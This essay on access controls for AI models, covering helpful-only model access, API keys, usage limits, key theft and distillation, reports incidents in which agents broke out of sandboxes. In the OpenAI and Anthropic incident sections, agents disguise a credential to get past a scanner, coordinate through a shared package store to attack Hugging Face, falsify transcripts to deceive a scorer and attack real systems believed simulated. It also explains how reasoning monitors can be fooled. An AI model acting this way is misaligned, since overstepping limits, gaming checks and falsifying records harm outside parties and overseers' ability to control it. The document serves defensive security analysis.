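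An allowlist of programs lets a device run only software that the company has approved, so a malicious attachment cannot run even if a careless employee opens it. Allowlists of programs and lists of permitted commands for coding agents share a weakness, which is that a permitted action can lead to one that nobody approved. Anthropic notes that some users let its coding agent edit files that other software then runs automatically, so the agent can in effect run unapproved commands.

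### Logs tied to a named person

If a log records the person behind each action, investigators can see who did what, and employees who know this have a reason not to misuse their access. For an agent's actions, the log should record both the agent and the person who started it.

In the case of the deleted jobs, Anthropic had no record of that employee's use of AI, so it learned of the problem from the deletion itself and could not confirm its explanation. In its public roadmap for safety work, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

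There are good reasons for some gaps in the records. A fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees opted out of automated monitoring of their coding agent, in some cases because they worked with customer data that the monitor couldn't yet handle with enough privacy. These gaps are still a problem, because a security team would particularly want to see work on sensitive data.

### Why helpful-only models need a smaller circle of users

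A model's trained refusals give some protection no matter who is asking, but a helpful-only model lacks them. If an intruder takes over an engineer's account, or the engineer turns out to be malicious, the helpful-only model will help with weapons or hacking. Each extra user is another account that someone could steal and another person the company has to trust, so it makes sense to give access only to people whose work needs the model.

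This argument applies mainly to using the model. Losing the helpful-only weights to a thief would be only slightly worse than losing the ordinary version's, because the thief could train away the ordinary version's refusals, so both sets of weights need the strictest protection.

People who request a model with fewer safeguards need to specify which safeguards they want removed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. These models ran without the classifiers and monitoring used with the public versions, but they still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models. A request for "the model without safeguards" could mean a model without classifiers and monitoring, a model without safety training, or a model without any of these. The person approving the request should allow the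 smallest reduction in safeguards that the test requires.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, argues for a stronger default standard for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public one. This could cover helpful-only models, models with extra training in hacking, and model organisms, which researchers train to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour. The essay warns that small research versions may never be evaluated, and proposes that companies keep an inventory of their internal models and automatically screen each one. This seems a necessary first step, because a company cannot restrict a helpful-only model if it doesn't know that a team has made one.

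### An example: a helpful-only model for two weeks

Suppose an engineer wants to test whether a new classifier catches dangerous answers about biology. She needs a helpful-only model for two weeks, because the ordinary model's refusals would leave few dangerous answers to test the classifier on. A company using the controls above might handle her request as follows.

In her request, a researcher names the model, the purpose, the dates and the safeguards she needs removed. The access system checks that she is a current employee in a research role and has completed the required training. Her project lead confirms that the test needs this model and that a less permissive one wouldn't be enough. Someone on the safeguards team, who doesn't report to the project lead, then approves or rejects the request.

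Approval adds one permission to the engineer's account, for this model only. She can use the model from a company laptop with her hardware key, inside a test environment that has no internet access. Her test script gets its own credential, linked to her name and capped at 2,000 requests a day. A separate program adds the credential to each request, so nothing in the test environment can read it. The model has no tools, because the test needs only text. Neither the engineer nor the script can change the model's configuration or read its weights.

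The system logs the request, both approvals, and every question and answer, along with the account that sent each question. The requester can't edit this log. If the script sends questions about anything other than biology, or somebody tries to log in from an unapproved device, the system alerts the security team.

At the end of the fourteenth day, the engineer's permission and the script's credential expire automatically. The system then sends one request with the old credential to confirm that it is refused. The engineer deletes the dangerous answers or moves them to restricted storage, since they are just as dangerous after her access ends. She makes a new request if she needs another week. If she changes teams on day nine, she loses access that day.

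This procedure would stop an intruder who had only the engineer's password, and it would keep the script from reaching other models or the internet. It wouldn't stop the engineer herself from asking for weapons instructions and copying out the answer by hand. The log would probably reveal this later, which might deter her somewhat but would help little if she had already passed the instructions on.

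### What developers say they do

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked developers which safeguards they required for broad internal deployment. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected all five safeguards listed: protections against misuse while the model runs, time-limited access to helpful-only models for staff with a research need, at least 30 days of logs, analysis of all internal interactions, and live monitoring of suspicious outputs. xAI selected only the logs and reported no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, which calls for additional safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, and said it had no such models at the time.

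In the Future of Life Institute's survey from late 2025, two companies said they gave time-limited access to helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need. One of the two also kept logs for at least 30 days, and the other had protections against misuse while the model ran. Another company replied that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. No company said in this edition that it analysed every internal interaction. The companies reported all of this themselves, and a ticked box on the survey doesn't show how many people have access or how often companies reject applications.

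Anthropic has published much more detail. Besides those described above, its list of ten controls includes a block on saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter and central security monitoring for unusual activity.

Anthropic designed these controls to protect the weights against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not claim that they would stop state programmes that specifically target the company, around ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. It considers insiders sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

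*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats the ten controls and the exclusions, and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls work less well than the list suggests.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* places leading developers at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND. A level 3 system can probably withstand criminal syndicates or insider threats, and a level 4 system can probably withstand most standard operations by the institutions with the strongest hacking abilities. The essay counts Anthropic's program allowlist as a level 4 measure, but not its egress limits, because they work through the network rather than through hardware. Because Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it aims to stop, even level 3 may overstate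 its protection against its own staff.

### Tying internal access to evaluation results

An employee's access normally depends on their job. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research proposed in 2025 that internal access should also depend on what the model can do. Before staff used a new model, the company would test it for dangerous capabilities and especially for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company would decide in advance which results would trigger which restrictions. Apollo calls these trigger points tripwires.

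A team of employees would run the tests and report to an independent board. The board would decide whether to deploy the model internally, who could use it and for what. Selected security researchers might get full access, while product and sales staff got limited access or none. Restrictions could include two-person approval, access tokens that expire, usage limits, and a cap on the share of critical code that the model may write on its own. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable, and the same rules would apply to AI systems that use other AI systems.

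Linking access restrictions to a model's capability makes sense because a new model may greatly increase the harm someone could do with an employee's account, even if the employee is as trustworthy as before. But the proposal slows research, because it restricts access to the model that would help researchers most. If approval takes two working days, most teams could accept the delay for a ten-day test, but a researcher may decide not to bother with a one-hour experiment.

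Apollo responds that tripwires limit the burden, because a company doesn't have to act until a model triggers one. Apollo doesn't estimate the delay, and its argument will become less convincing as models improve and more of them reach the tripwires.

Anthropic has started running workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure how much productivity it would lose under much tighter security, according to its roadmap update of 19 October 2026. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments in the near future. It gave no figures for the lost productivity. From April 2026, Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to broader work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

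Apollo's proposal also depends on early, reliable tests. At least one company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. As *AI Behind Closed Doors* acknowledges, a scheming model might also do badly on the tests deliberately, and the company would then give too many people access to it. A company can reduce this risk by giving each new model to a small group of users first and adding more as evidence accumulates, instead of opening it to all staff and restricting access after a bad result.

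## When internal access controls are enough

Some internal deployments need little more than a short list of authorised users. Suppose a housing association lets forty of its staff use a model to summarise the minutes of its meetings. An employee logs in under her own name, pastes in the minutes and reads the summary. The model has no tools, so it can't send the summary to anyone or act on it. It is also no more capable than models anyone can use online. If the summary looks wrong, she can check it against the minutes.

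The argument for relying only on limits to who may use a model has five premises:

- The users are few, and the organisation knows who they are.
- The organisation can hold them accountable for what they do.
- The model causes harm only through users' requests.
- The effects stay inside the organisation.
- No single misuse could be catastrophic.

All five premises hold for the housing association. A classifier that searched every summary for weapons instructions would cost money and almost certainly find nothing. An AI company can make the same argument about its own staff, and each premise is somewhat plausible in that case.

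### The case for each premise, and the objections

Unlike a public service with millions of accounts, a company with few users can vet each of them before granting access, and its security team can learn each account's usual activity. If an account normally used to summarise contracts is used to ask about viruses at three in the morning, someone can phone its owner.

But an organization can have many internal users. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's roughly 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations with its models while the biological-weapons classifiers were off. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would misuse a model to cause serious harm. A group of 50,000 would contain about five such people. The chance of finding one among the housing association's forty staff would be about 1 in 250.

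Accountability is an advantage of internal deployment. An employee who misuses a model may lose her job and face prosecution, while an anonymous customer may lose only an account and can open another. This deters people who expect the company to identify them, but not an agent, which has no job to lose. Holding an engineer responsible for her agents gives her a reason to set them up carefully, but she can't watch every step of an overnight run.

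The idea that harm comes only through requests fits a model without tools very well, because such a model does nothing until someone sends it text and stops once it has answered. To cause harm, a person has to ask for something harmful or act on a bad answer, so a list of authorised users covers nearly everyone who could do either. The idea fits an agent less well, because the user asks for a result and the agent selects the steps.

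The user might have forbidden some of those steps. METR's May 2026 assessment of internal models documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their test environments, made up results or tried to cover their tracks. The total doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because companies run agents many times.

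An organisation has good reasons to expect the effects of internal use to stay inside the organisation. It owns the network, can disconnect machines from the internet and can restore deleted files from backups. If something goes wrong, the damage falls mainly on the organisation that accepted the risk. However, few working networks are completely closed. Engineers need software from public sources, and their programs need cloud services, so a machine without its own internet connection may still be able to connect to one that is online.

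Finally, most misuse is minor. An employee might leak a document or delete a folder, and the organisation can deal with the damage afterwards. If the model is no better than public ones, a malicious employee gains little from it. This reasoning is much weaker for the most capable models, especially versions that don't refuse harmful requests, because nobody can take back a useful answer about building a biological weapon.

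An agent's own behaviour could also cause a catastrophe. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says the company raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Even a low risk of catastrophe justifies a second safeguard if it is affordable.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI gave its staff limited access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had tested it before giving staff access, and monitored their use of it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what the tests had missed.

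In one internal evaluation, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Although OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. A sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published its result. Earlier models had given up on this step.

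OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leaked method, a faster way to train a small model, was fairly harmless, but OpenAI would have had just as little chance of recalling something more dangerous.

On another task, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential, and said in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

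These cases count against the premise that harm comes only through users' requests. In the speedrun, the model did something the request had explicitly ruled out. The speedrun also counts against the premise that effects stay internal, since the result reached the public despite the sandbox. If OpenAI had halved the number of authorised users, it would probably have had fewer such runs, but any remaining user could have started one with an innocent request.

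Limited access was still useful because, with a small, monitored deployment, OpenAI could notice the problems early and pause access before many people depended on the model. It then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole course of a run and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume the run after a false alarm.

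OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model, without a good reason, logged in to the same user's other machines and tried to get into other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

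The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI didn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of actions the safeguards caught. It couldn't reconstruct the original conditions perfectly, and the model behaves somewhat randomly, so a replayed run might not include the original misbehaviour. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so these incidents are an easier test than new kinds of failure would be. And an attempt to stop every program on a machine seems low in severity partly because it didn't work.

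Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. It was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that other agents had probably broken into another company during tests without this monitoring.

### How the Hugging Face incident happened

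Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took private code and a limited amount of internal data. No employee had asked them to do this. The breach happened because the agents could reach too much and no one was watching them closely enough.

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. Leaving out these classifiers is normal when testing what a model can do, but the agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its customer products and without auto-review, in which another model checks risky commands before they run.

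OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many training runs, but it hadn't extended this monitoring to the ExploitGym tests. Agents practising break-ins in those tests therefore had less supervision than most of the agents helping engineers with ordinary code.

The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store. Many separate workloads shared one credential for this store. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began using the store to post requests for help and share what they had found. In late June, agents used the shared credential as a starting point for gaining administrator access to the store.

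OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the credential alone can't explain the break-in. On 8 July, agents created another message board in the store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they could do this with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Removing the credential wasn't enough because the store still let its users see one another's activity.

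The store also gave the agents an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI had blocked their direct access, but the store needed a connection to fetch packages from public sources, and the agents found ways to send their own requests through the store. A reviewer who checked only the agents' permissions would have concluded that they had no internet access. To find the route, the reviewer would also have had to check the permissions of every service the agents could use.

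### Warnings before the break-in

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

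Heavy activity by the agents put the store out of service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, and the company rebuilt it and reported one of the weaknesses to the supplier. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June.

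The agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this delay of about a week as one of the main findings. In the meantime, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

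By 27 June, OpenAI had evidence that isolated agents were communicating and using a service to move beyond their test environment, which should have been enough to stop the tests. The people who had this information either lacked the authority to stop the work or didn't think it was serious enough to do so. Better login controls wouldn't have fixed this, because OpenAI needed a rule that such an alert stops the run until someone shows that it is safe to continue.

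### METR's account of the agents

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

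Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the attack. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many already had the required answer but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

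OpenAI's instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target program. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside this task. One agent noted that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A person at OpenAI could have refused permission, but nothing in the system checked whether the second agent was allowed to give it.

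Some agents declined to take part in the attack, which is a good sign about their training. But METR counted 533 agents as active on the board before and during the attack, and over 90 per cent of them took part. A safeguard that depends on each agent's judgement wouldn't have protected Hugging Face.

The logs weren't fully reliable either, because about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer rather than human investigators. Still, a company that relies on logs to hold anyone accountable has to keep them where agents can't alter what goes into them.

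METR's investigation had substantial limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The team found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account.

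The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and restricted the investigation to one week. According to METR, the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. METR also credits OpenAI with answering its questions openly and twice inviting the team back to examine more data.

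### Whether other safeguards would have prevented it

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity. Its hacking classifiers would have marked the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. When the company ran its auto-review model on some of the recorded runs, it found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

OpenAI also created a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Using the software and standing instructions from a customer product could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one passage of the technical report. In a later passage, it names Codex, its coding tool, and gives the rate as less than 1 per cent of the baseline, which is an equivalent reduction. The passages may describe two experiments or the same one.

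The passage about Codex describes the experiments, including the one on auto-review, as preliminary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary that most readers are more likely to see, leaves this out.

Even if a hundredfold reduction had cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven, those seven could still have done serious damage, because agents shared their discoveries and only one needed to find a way in. This comparison is rough, since the new test didn't reproduce the whole incident. Fewer agents would presumably have taken longer to find a way in, which might have given OpenAI time to notice.

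OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running at the time. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the result shows that the current system can recognise this attack but is much weaker evidence that it would recognise a different one. An early alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and responders had already let a run continue after the alert in June.

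METR didn't verify these claims. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope, and it hadn't seen the company's technical report before publication. METR does say in a footnote that the hacking classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, which gives some independent support to OpenAI's claim about them.

Some production safeguards would have blocked the test itself, so OpenAI couldn't have switched them all on. But it could have kept the classifiers off and used other software to monitor for agents leaving the test environment. A company that removes a safeguard for a good reason should work out which others it can keep and what it needs to add.

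### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the internal research model responsible for most of the attack and locked away its weights. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. For its more capable Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools for any purpose.

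The company is also closing indirect routes to the internet. High-risk workloads may access, at most, a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. They must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network restrictions, so an agent that gets past one layer still faces the other.

Staff who receive a severe alert now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. These measures address the right weaknesses, though OpenAI was still introducing many of them when it published its account. It acknowledged that the work had delayed its research at significant cost.

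### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three cases of unauthorised access that it disclosed on 30 July 2026. It later found another from January. An outside partner had built all the tests. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open, so the models didn't have to escape from anything to reach it.

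In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers reran the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

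The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that an April incident had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, until Anthropic found it in August.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors are another reason for caution about OpenAI's claims for monitoring. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught these behaviours. But new monitors that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's explanation that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes, so it also needs independent evidence, such as a record of network connections.

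On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly its own, while it added more layers. A new classifier blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

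Anthropic asked outside testers to work without internet access by default, check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the tasks are solvable. It also asked them to tell the model exactly which systems it may attack and to have a monitor that can end the test. Anthropic was also building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Authorised employees can cause accidents as well as misuse their access, so these controls seem right for tools that can do so much from a single instruction.

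### Conditions for relying on user limits alone

Limits on who may use a model are enough by themselves when all of these conditions hold:

- Each user has an individual account, and the group is small enough for someone to review the list and investigate unusual use.
- The model can't take actions, either with tools of its own or through software that carries out its answers automatically.
- A person who can recognise a serious mistake reads each answer before anyone relies on it.
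- The model has no connection, direct or indirect, through which it could affect outside systems.
- A malicious user could do little more with the model than with publicly available tools.

The condition about actions matters most for preventing incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that only returns text to a reader can still be wrong, but it can't spend hours trying to escape a sandbox. A highly capable helpful-only model fails the condition about malicious users even if it has no tools.

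An organisation also has to recheck the conditions when the software changes. Suppose the housing association's supplier adds a feature that automatically emails each summary to everyone who attended the meeting, including tenants and outside contractors. The same forty employees can log in, but a summary that mistakenly includes a tenant's medical details can now reach outsiders before any employee reads it. The association could switch the feature off or require an employee to read and send each email.

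## What API keys control and what they cannot prove

The housing association can check its forty users against a list, but a company that sells access to a model has never met most of its customers. It therefore gives each account an API key and applies its rules to every request made with that key.

### How a key works, from issue to revocation

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against an alleged ring of key thieves, describes how customers get and use keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A customer opens an account, gives an accurate name, location and contact details, and accepts Microsoft's terms. The customer's key is a string of 52 random letters and digits. Even if all the letters are lower-case, there are 36⁵², or roughly 10⁸¹, possible keys. Nobody will find a working one by guessing, so thieves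 look for copies of existing keys.

The customer's program needs a copy of the key to send, and the provider needs a way to recognise it. The provider can store a hash of the key instead of the key itself. A hash is a scrambled value that the server can check an incoming key against, but that nobody can practically turn back into the key, so a thief who copied the provider's database would get no usable keys. Microsoft lets customers view their keys again in Azure's control panel, which is convenient but requires Microsoft to keep the keys in a recoverable form.

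The customer's copy is usually easier to steal. Programmers sometimes type the key into a program's code that is later published, and thieves run software that searches public code for such keys. An encrypted store that passes the key to the program only when the program runs keeps the key out of the code, though an intruder who breaks into the store may still get it.

A program sends its API key with every request, in a header separate from the text for the model. The provider's server finds the key's account, checks that the key is still active, and applies the account's permissions and limits. Unless the provider has added other checks, anyone with a copy of the key can use it from any computer, so the key identifies the account but not the person using it.

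An API key doesn't show who is using a model, even when nobody has stolen the key. If a hotel chain puts a booking assistant on its website, for example, its server might send thousands of guests' questions to the model with one key, so the provider sees a single customer. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for their users' conduct, but Microsoft still can't identify a user from the key alone.

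Microsoft advises customers who use keys to replace them regularly, a practice called rotation. The hotel chain creates a second key, moves its server over to it, confirms that no requests are still arriving with the first key, and then deletes the first. If someone had stolen the first key, it stops working for them at that point, even if nobody noticed the theft. In an emergency, the customer or the provider can revoke a key immediately. Later requests with that key then fail, whether they come from a thief or from the customer's own programs.

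### What keys add to an external deployment

Some model servers don't require keys. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* reports that Sysdig, a cloud security company, found attackers powering an automated hacking tool with someone else's model, which was open to the internet and required no authentication. The owner of such a server can switch it off but has no individual accounts to limit or ban.

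API keys let a provider trace each request to an account. Unless a customer has permission to opt out, Microsoft Azure keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and separates them by customer, so investigators can see what each customer's account produced. If investigators confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft can suspend that customer without interrupting service for others. Without keys, Microsoft would have to block network addresses, which are easy to change, or close the service to everyone.

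Keys also let a customer keep its own programs apart, as RAND advises. The hotel chain might have a second program that sorts guest reviews every night. With separate keys, the chain can limit the review program to one cheap model and 5,000 requests a day. If that key leaks, the chain knows which program it came from and can revoke it while guests keep booking rooms.

A provider can't judge the content of a request by checking its API key, and needs a classifier or a human reviewer for that. If either finds a harmful request, the provider can use the key to connect it to everything else sent from the account.

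### The arithmetic of usage limits

Usage limits matter most against someone who wants a very large number of answers, such as a competitor using them to train a copycat model, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but their terms often forbid competitors from distilling them.

Suppose a competitor wants 10 million answers and the provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day. With one account, the job takes 10,000 days, or more than 27 years. In general, it takes N ÷ (k × r) days, where N is the number of answers, k is the number of accounts and r is the daily limit for each account.

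| Accounts | Requests a day | Days to collect 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1 |

The daily limit on each key determines how many accounts the competitor needs, and the sign-up check determines what each account costs to open. Opening 1,000 accounts costs almost nothing if each takes only an email address, but $50,000 if each takes $50 worth of effort or forged documents. Halving the limit doubles the number of accounts needed, but it also halves what an honest customer can do. A limit per key therefore does little to stop the competitor unless the sign-up check makes accounts expensive to open.

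Banning accounts forces the competitor to open more of them. If an account lasts L days before the provider bans it, it produces at most r × L answers, so the competitor needs at least N ÷ (r × L) accounts in total. That comes to 1,000 accounts if each lasts ten days and 10,000 if each lasts one day. Faster detection raises this number without reducing anyone else's allowance, provided that the provider bans the right accounts.

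The provider also has to count usage across all of an account's keys. If each key has its own allowance, a customer can use more by creating more keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that thieves who can create more keys or accounts inside a victim's cloud account get around limits this way. RAND recommends limiting requests per "source entity", which avoids the problem if the provider treats the whole account as one entity.

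Fake accounts can make up most of a provider's new sign-ups. After Microsoft acted in 2023 against a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, sign-up traffic fell by about 60 per cent. Microsoft or its partners had been identifying a similar share of sign-ups as abusive, but only after the accounts were open. The figure is for general Microsoft accounts and may not apply to AI services, but it suggests that checking people at sign-up can save a lot of work later.

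### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Checking new customers doesn't stop a thief who uses an approved customer's key. Microsoft had eligibility criteria for the Azure OpenAI Service, but thieves got in with the keys of customers who had already met those criteria.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using a customer's API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and it began a company-wide security response. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) attributes the abuse to a network it calls Storm-2139. Some members built tools, others supplied them to users, often for payment, and the users made thousands of abusive images.

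Microsoft has said publicly that the keys came from customers who had left them exposed online. In its complaint, however, the company says it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all of them, but it alleges systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

The key checks did not detect the theft because the stolen keys were valid. Microsoft noticed it because of the content the thieves made, and might have taken much longer to notice thieves who made ordinary content. The complaint lists three people who allegedly used the stolen access but don't appear to have made any forbidden content. Even a perfect content filter would not have stopped them, so someone would have had to notice an unusual bill or pattern of use.

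Microsoft strengthened its filters and helped the affected customers improve their security. In December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people. The following month, Microsoft lawyer Steven Masada announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that a court order had let the company seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group began to blame one another, and some apparently sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, the company named four defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

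These are still Microsoft's allegations, but the lawsuit seems to have disrupted the group more than revoking keys did, since a thief whose key stops working can switch to another. However, the lawsuit took about five months to file, and few companies that lose a key could pursue the thieves across several countries.

Thieves also steal keys to resell the computing power. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) uses the name "LLMjacking" for running AI models at a hacked company's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one of Google's cases, in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The thief supplied a service that sold unlimited access for about $60 a month. The service announced several outages, probably because victims had found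 the thefts and revoked their keys.

The thief averaged more than 1,000 calls a minute. Anthropic's fourth-tier limit of 4,000 a minute, which a large customer may need, would not have blocked any of them. The lowest paid tier's limit of 50 a minute would have held the thief to at most 24,000 calls in eight hours. A customer that asks for a much higher limit than it needs also lets anyone who steals its key make that many calls.

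### Fraudulent accounts and model copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic didn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. It alleged that the companies got around this through resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts. Roughly 24,000 accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

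This averages about 670 exchanges per account in total. A limit of 1,000 requests a day wouldn't have slowed the average account, and even at 50 requests a minute, it could have finished in under 14 minutes. Accounts differed widely, though. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each made thousands on average, and a strict daily limit would have slowed them more.

Banning individual accounts didn't solve the problem, because the resellers replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

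Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. One request for careful data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts, all targeting one narrow ability, are hard to explain as normal use. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic identified the companies using network addresses and technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity.

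Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

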